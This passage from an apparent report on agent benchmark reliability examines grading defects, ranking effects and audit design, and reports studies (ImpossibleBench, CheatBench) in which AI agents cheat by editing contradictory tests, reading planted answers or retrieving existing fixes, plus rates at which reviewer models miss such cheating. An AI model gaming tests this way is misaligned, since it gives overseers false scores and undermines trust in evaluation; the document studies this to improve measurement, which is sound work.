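The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) provides a clear example of published scores that were too low. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) compares two scaffolds that HAL tested on tau-bench's airline tasks: Tool-Calling, which was written for the benchmark, and Generalist, which is meant for any task. Across nine models and the 41 tasks that involve the database, Generalist scored 13 points lower. This gap made it look as if a general-purpose agent performed much worse because of its flexibility.

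HAL recorded many of Generalist's runs as failures without grading them. The tau-bench grader starts only when a conversation formally ends, either because the agent hands the customer over to a human or because the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. Generalist sends a closing message and exits, usually without getting that signal. The grader checked 98% of Tool-Calling's runs but only 51% of Generalist's.

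Liu replayed the ungraded runs and applied the benchmark's own grading rule. Generalist's score rose from 30% to 43%, and the gap between the scaffolds disappeared. HAL's maintainers reproduced the error and added a warning to the leaderboard, but left the scores unchanged.

The corrected score may be too high. Most of the gain came from tasks whose correct solution only reads the database, and an agent that does nothing also passes those tasks. On tasks that require changing the database, the score rose only from 28% to 33%. That gain is real, because the agent made the required change in all 23 newly passing runs of those tasks.

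Missing grades may also explain some of the HAL airline scores that fall below the do-nothing agent's 38%. That possibility makes those scores weaker evidence that agents make changes they should have refused.

### Measured changes in scores

The table lists the main cases in which someone measured how much a defect, or an attempt to fix one, changed a score. It omits OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro because they counted faulty tasks but did not measure the effect on scores.

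| Test and change | Original score | Size in points | Sample | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, 28 tasks repaired | Too low | About 4 on average, up to 12 | 19 agents | Buchanan and colleagues |
| Terminal-Bench, resource limits removed | Too low, if the limits were a defect | 6 | One Claude model | Anthropic |
| tau-bench airline on HAL, missing grades added | Too low | 13 | One scaffold, 41 tasks | Liu |
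| OSWorld, broken Chrome tasks | Too low | Up to 28 | One agent, 46 tasks | Zhu and colleagues |
| Cybench, cheated passes found | Too high | At least 0.3% of runs | CAISI's old transcripts | CAISI |
| SWE-bench Verified, outdated images replaced | Too high | 5 | IQuest-Coder | IQuestLab |
| Cybench, rule against cheating added | Too high | 6 to 7 | 22 models, 23 tasks | Dreadnode |
| Terminal-Bench, runs with answer files replaced | Too high | 10 | ForgeCode | DebugML |
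| SWE-Bench Pro, history removed and network restricted | Too high | Under 1 to 21 | Several models | Cursor |
| KernelBench, more thorough tests | Too high | 31 | Programs from an earlier project | Zhu and colleagues |
| CVE-Bench, check for timed attacks repaired | Too high | Up to 32.5 | Nine tasks | Zhu and colleagues |

The rows for IQuest-Coder, ForgeCode and HAL correct scores published in an announcement or on a leaderboard. Many of the others compare two set-ups that the auditors ran themselves. These comparisons show how much a defect can change a score, but not that a particular published score was wrong by the same amount.

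### Why the table gives no average error

More scores in the table were too high than too low, but this is weak evidence about agent tests in general, because the kind of error auditors find depends on which results they check. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 kept failing, and most of the problems it found were tests that reject correct work. Shao and colleagues audited passing runs on Frontier Science, so the only scoring error they could find was undeserved credit.

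Two such audits can disagree about the same benchmark even when both are accurate. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 runs with the defect rates of case A in the error model. It passes 490 runs, of which 20 are false passes, and fails 510, of which 30 are spurious failures. An auditor who checks only the passes would conclude that the score is 2 points too high, and one who checks only the failures would conclude that it is 3 points too low. The score is actually 1 point too low, but neither auditor can find this without checking both passes and failures.

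Auditors also start with suspicious cases. Poolside investigated a jump of 20 points, and a score that is off by a few points would rarely get the same attention. Who does the audit may matter too, because a developer has a reason to look for defects that lower its own scores, while outsiders have more reason to question a rival's high score. Audits that found little are probably less likely to be published, because large errors are more interesting to read about.

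Less selective searches find lower rates. CAISI did not preselect suspicious runs, and it found rates of 0.3% on Cybench and 4.8% on CVE-Bench. The rate in HackDetect's nine remaining groups was 1.5%. These figures suggest the most striking cases are not typical. But both searches miss some false passes, neither looked for spurious failures, and CAISI's covered only older models.

### Whether rankings survive

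A defect that affects every agent equally changes their scores but not their order. In the error model, s = g + (1 − f − g)p. If all agents have the same f and g, and these add up to less than 1, the agent with the higher true solve rate p always has the higher score s. The defect narrows the gaps between scores, so with case A's rates, a true difference of 10 points becomes 9.

Repairing Terminal-Bench barely changed the order of the agents. HAL's missing grades had a larger effect on the order because they affected mainly one scaffold. Filling them in reversed 48 of the 351 pairwise comparisons (14%) among 27 runs of the benchmark by the two scaffolds. When the two scaffolds were compared on the same model, though, the better one changed for only one of the nine models. Cursor's restrictions on SWE-bench Multilingual also had an uneven effect, moving Composer 2.5 from ninth to last.

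A small correction can change rankings when scores are close together. In one release of tau2-bench, the maintainers corrected the grading of banking tasks and warned users that old and new scores were not comparable. According to Liu, the correction reversed only 4 of 136 pairwise comparisons, but it moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work that found that 24% of the top 50 positions on SWE-bench Verified were wrong because its tests missed faulty patches, although such patches passed on only about 5% of tasks.

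Regrading old runs can also create new errors. When Liu applied tau2-bench's revised airline criteria to 800 saved runs, 77 grades changed, some up and some down, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking. On telecom tasks, four sets of runs lost 59 to 82 points because the regrading software did not recognise the type of agent that had produced them. It rebuilt the environment without some of the tools the agent had used, then printed a score as usual. A set from a similar agent that the software did recognise kept its original score.

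### How unevenly models use the same shortcut

A shortcut open to every agent can still distort a comparison, because some agents use it more than others. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured this in *ImpossibleBench*, the experiment with impossible tasks that NIST cites. They changed the tests for 349 SWE-bench tasks to contradict the task text and told agents to follow the text. No agent could pass honestly, so p was zero and the pass rate directly measured g.

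GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks when the researchers changed one expected result, and 54% when they added a test that contradicted an existing one. With the contradictory test, o3 passed 49% and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%. On short programming problems with one changed result, GPT-5 passed only 2.9%, so a model's pass rate on one benchmark is a poor guide to its pass rate on another.

GPT-5, o3 and Opus 4.1 cheated at similar rates on the contradictory tests until Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and report a faulty task. GPT-5's rate then fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Opus 4.1's changed much less. A defect that had inflated all three models' scores about equally would then inflate Opus 4.1's the most. These rates don't apply to ordinary SWE-bench scores, because the agents in this experiment could read and edit the tests. When the researchers hid the tests, cheating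 almost disappeared.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models for the Center for AI Safety. In most of its ten categories, which range from mathematics to board games, the agent gets a task it should clearly do by itself and can find a planted clue to a shortcut. In one task, the agent has to work out from the scenery where a photograph was taken, but the image's metadata points to a file with the coordinates. Trying to read the coordinates counts as cheating, but noticing the clue does not.

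The software category uses 20 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and leaves the commit history and GitHub accessible. The prompt describes each task as a test for a job interview.

| Agent | SWE-Bench Pro tasks with a cheating attempt | Average over all ten categories |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 47% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10% | 46% |
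| Grok 4.7 | 15% | 78% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% | 39% |
| Kimi K3 | 53% | 70% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68% | 75% |

Three agents in CheatBench tried to find the existing fix on at least half the tasks, and three never did, although with only 20 tasks a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%. This spread is wide enough to change a ranking. An agent that honestly solves 40% of tasks overtakes one that honestly solves 50% if it turns more than a sixth of its failures into false passes (0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.5). CheatBench's rates don't measure this fraction of failures (g), because they include failed attempts to find the fix and attempts on tasks the agent could have solved.

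Each model's rate of cheating varied with the task, the scaffold and the prompt, so a tester cannot correct its score by subtracting a fixed amount. GPT-6 Sol never cheated on the software tasks but often did on others, while Muse Spark 1.3 cheated more on software than on average. Muse Spark's rate, averaged over nine categories, rose from 42% to 97% when Phan and colleagues replaced Meta's scaffold with Terminus-2. A prompt reminding the model to do its own work cut GPT-6 Astra's overall rate from 47% to 4%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's rose from 75% to 80% with the same reminder.

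Comparisons between older and newer models may also be distorted. On matched examples from four of the tasks, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than three newer models, and used fewer of those they found. If that is true of other older models, an unfixed shortcut could make progress look faster than it was. But newer models do not always cheat more, as Claude Opus 5.5's low rate shows.

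### A random-sample audit

An estimate for the whole field would require a random sample that includes both passes and failures. Zhu and colleagues already recommend sampling to estimate the effect of unavoidable flaws within a benchmark. An audit of many benchmarks could work as follows:

1. The auditors list the agent scores that developers and leaderboards published in a given period. They draw benchmarks at random, then scores from each benchmark.
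2. For each score, they draw passes and failures at random, whether or not anything looks suspicious.
3. Reviewers who do not know which model they are judging check whether the grader ran, whether the task was solvable, and whether the agent used a shortcut.
4. Where they find a defect, they repair it and repeat the run several times to see how often the agent passes.

Let a be the share of passes that would have been failures without the defects, and b the share of failures that would have been passes. The error in a score s is then:

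s − p = s·a − (1 − s)·b

In case A, a is 4.1% and b is 5.9%, so the error is −1 point. A sample of 500 passes and 500 failures would estimate the error to within about 1.4 points, which is not precise enough to establish whether the score was too high or too low. Detecting the error with 80% probability would take about 3,700 transcripts in total.

The number of benchmarks matters even more, because defects cluster in certain benchmarks, as HackDetect's range from 0% to 67% shows. If the error had a standard deviation of 10 points across benchmarks, the auditors would need about 100 benchmarks to estimate the average to within 2 points, no matter how many transcripts they read from each.

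Language models could do some of the reading, but people would still have to check their verdicts, because the models' mistakes are large compared with the errors the audit has to measure. *RH-Detect* (2026) reports that reviewer models wrongly flagged between 2.2% and 35.3% of sound transcripts. Among the 500 passes in the example, about 20 would be false, and the best of these reviewers would wrongly flag about 11 of the others, while the worst would flag about 170. Zhong and colleagues found that reviewer models also missed cases, catching only 42 to 65% of the cheating on their altered SWE-bench tasks.

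The auditors would also need transcripts for every score they sampled, and many testers do not publish them. An audit limited to testers who do could underestimate the errors, because those testers may be more careful than the rest. Developers could avoid this by giving the auditors confidential access to the selected runs.
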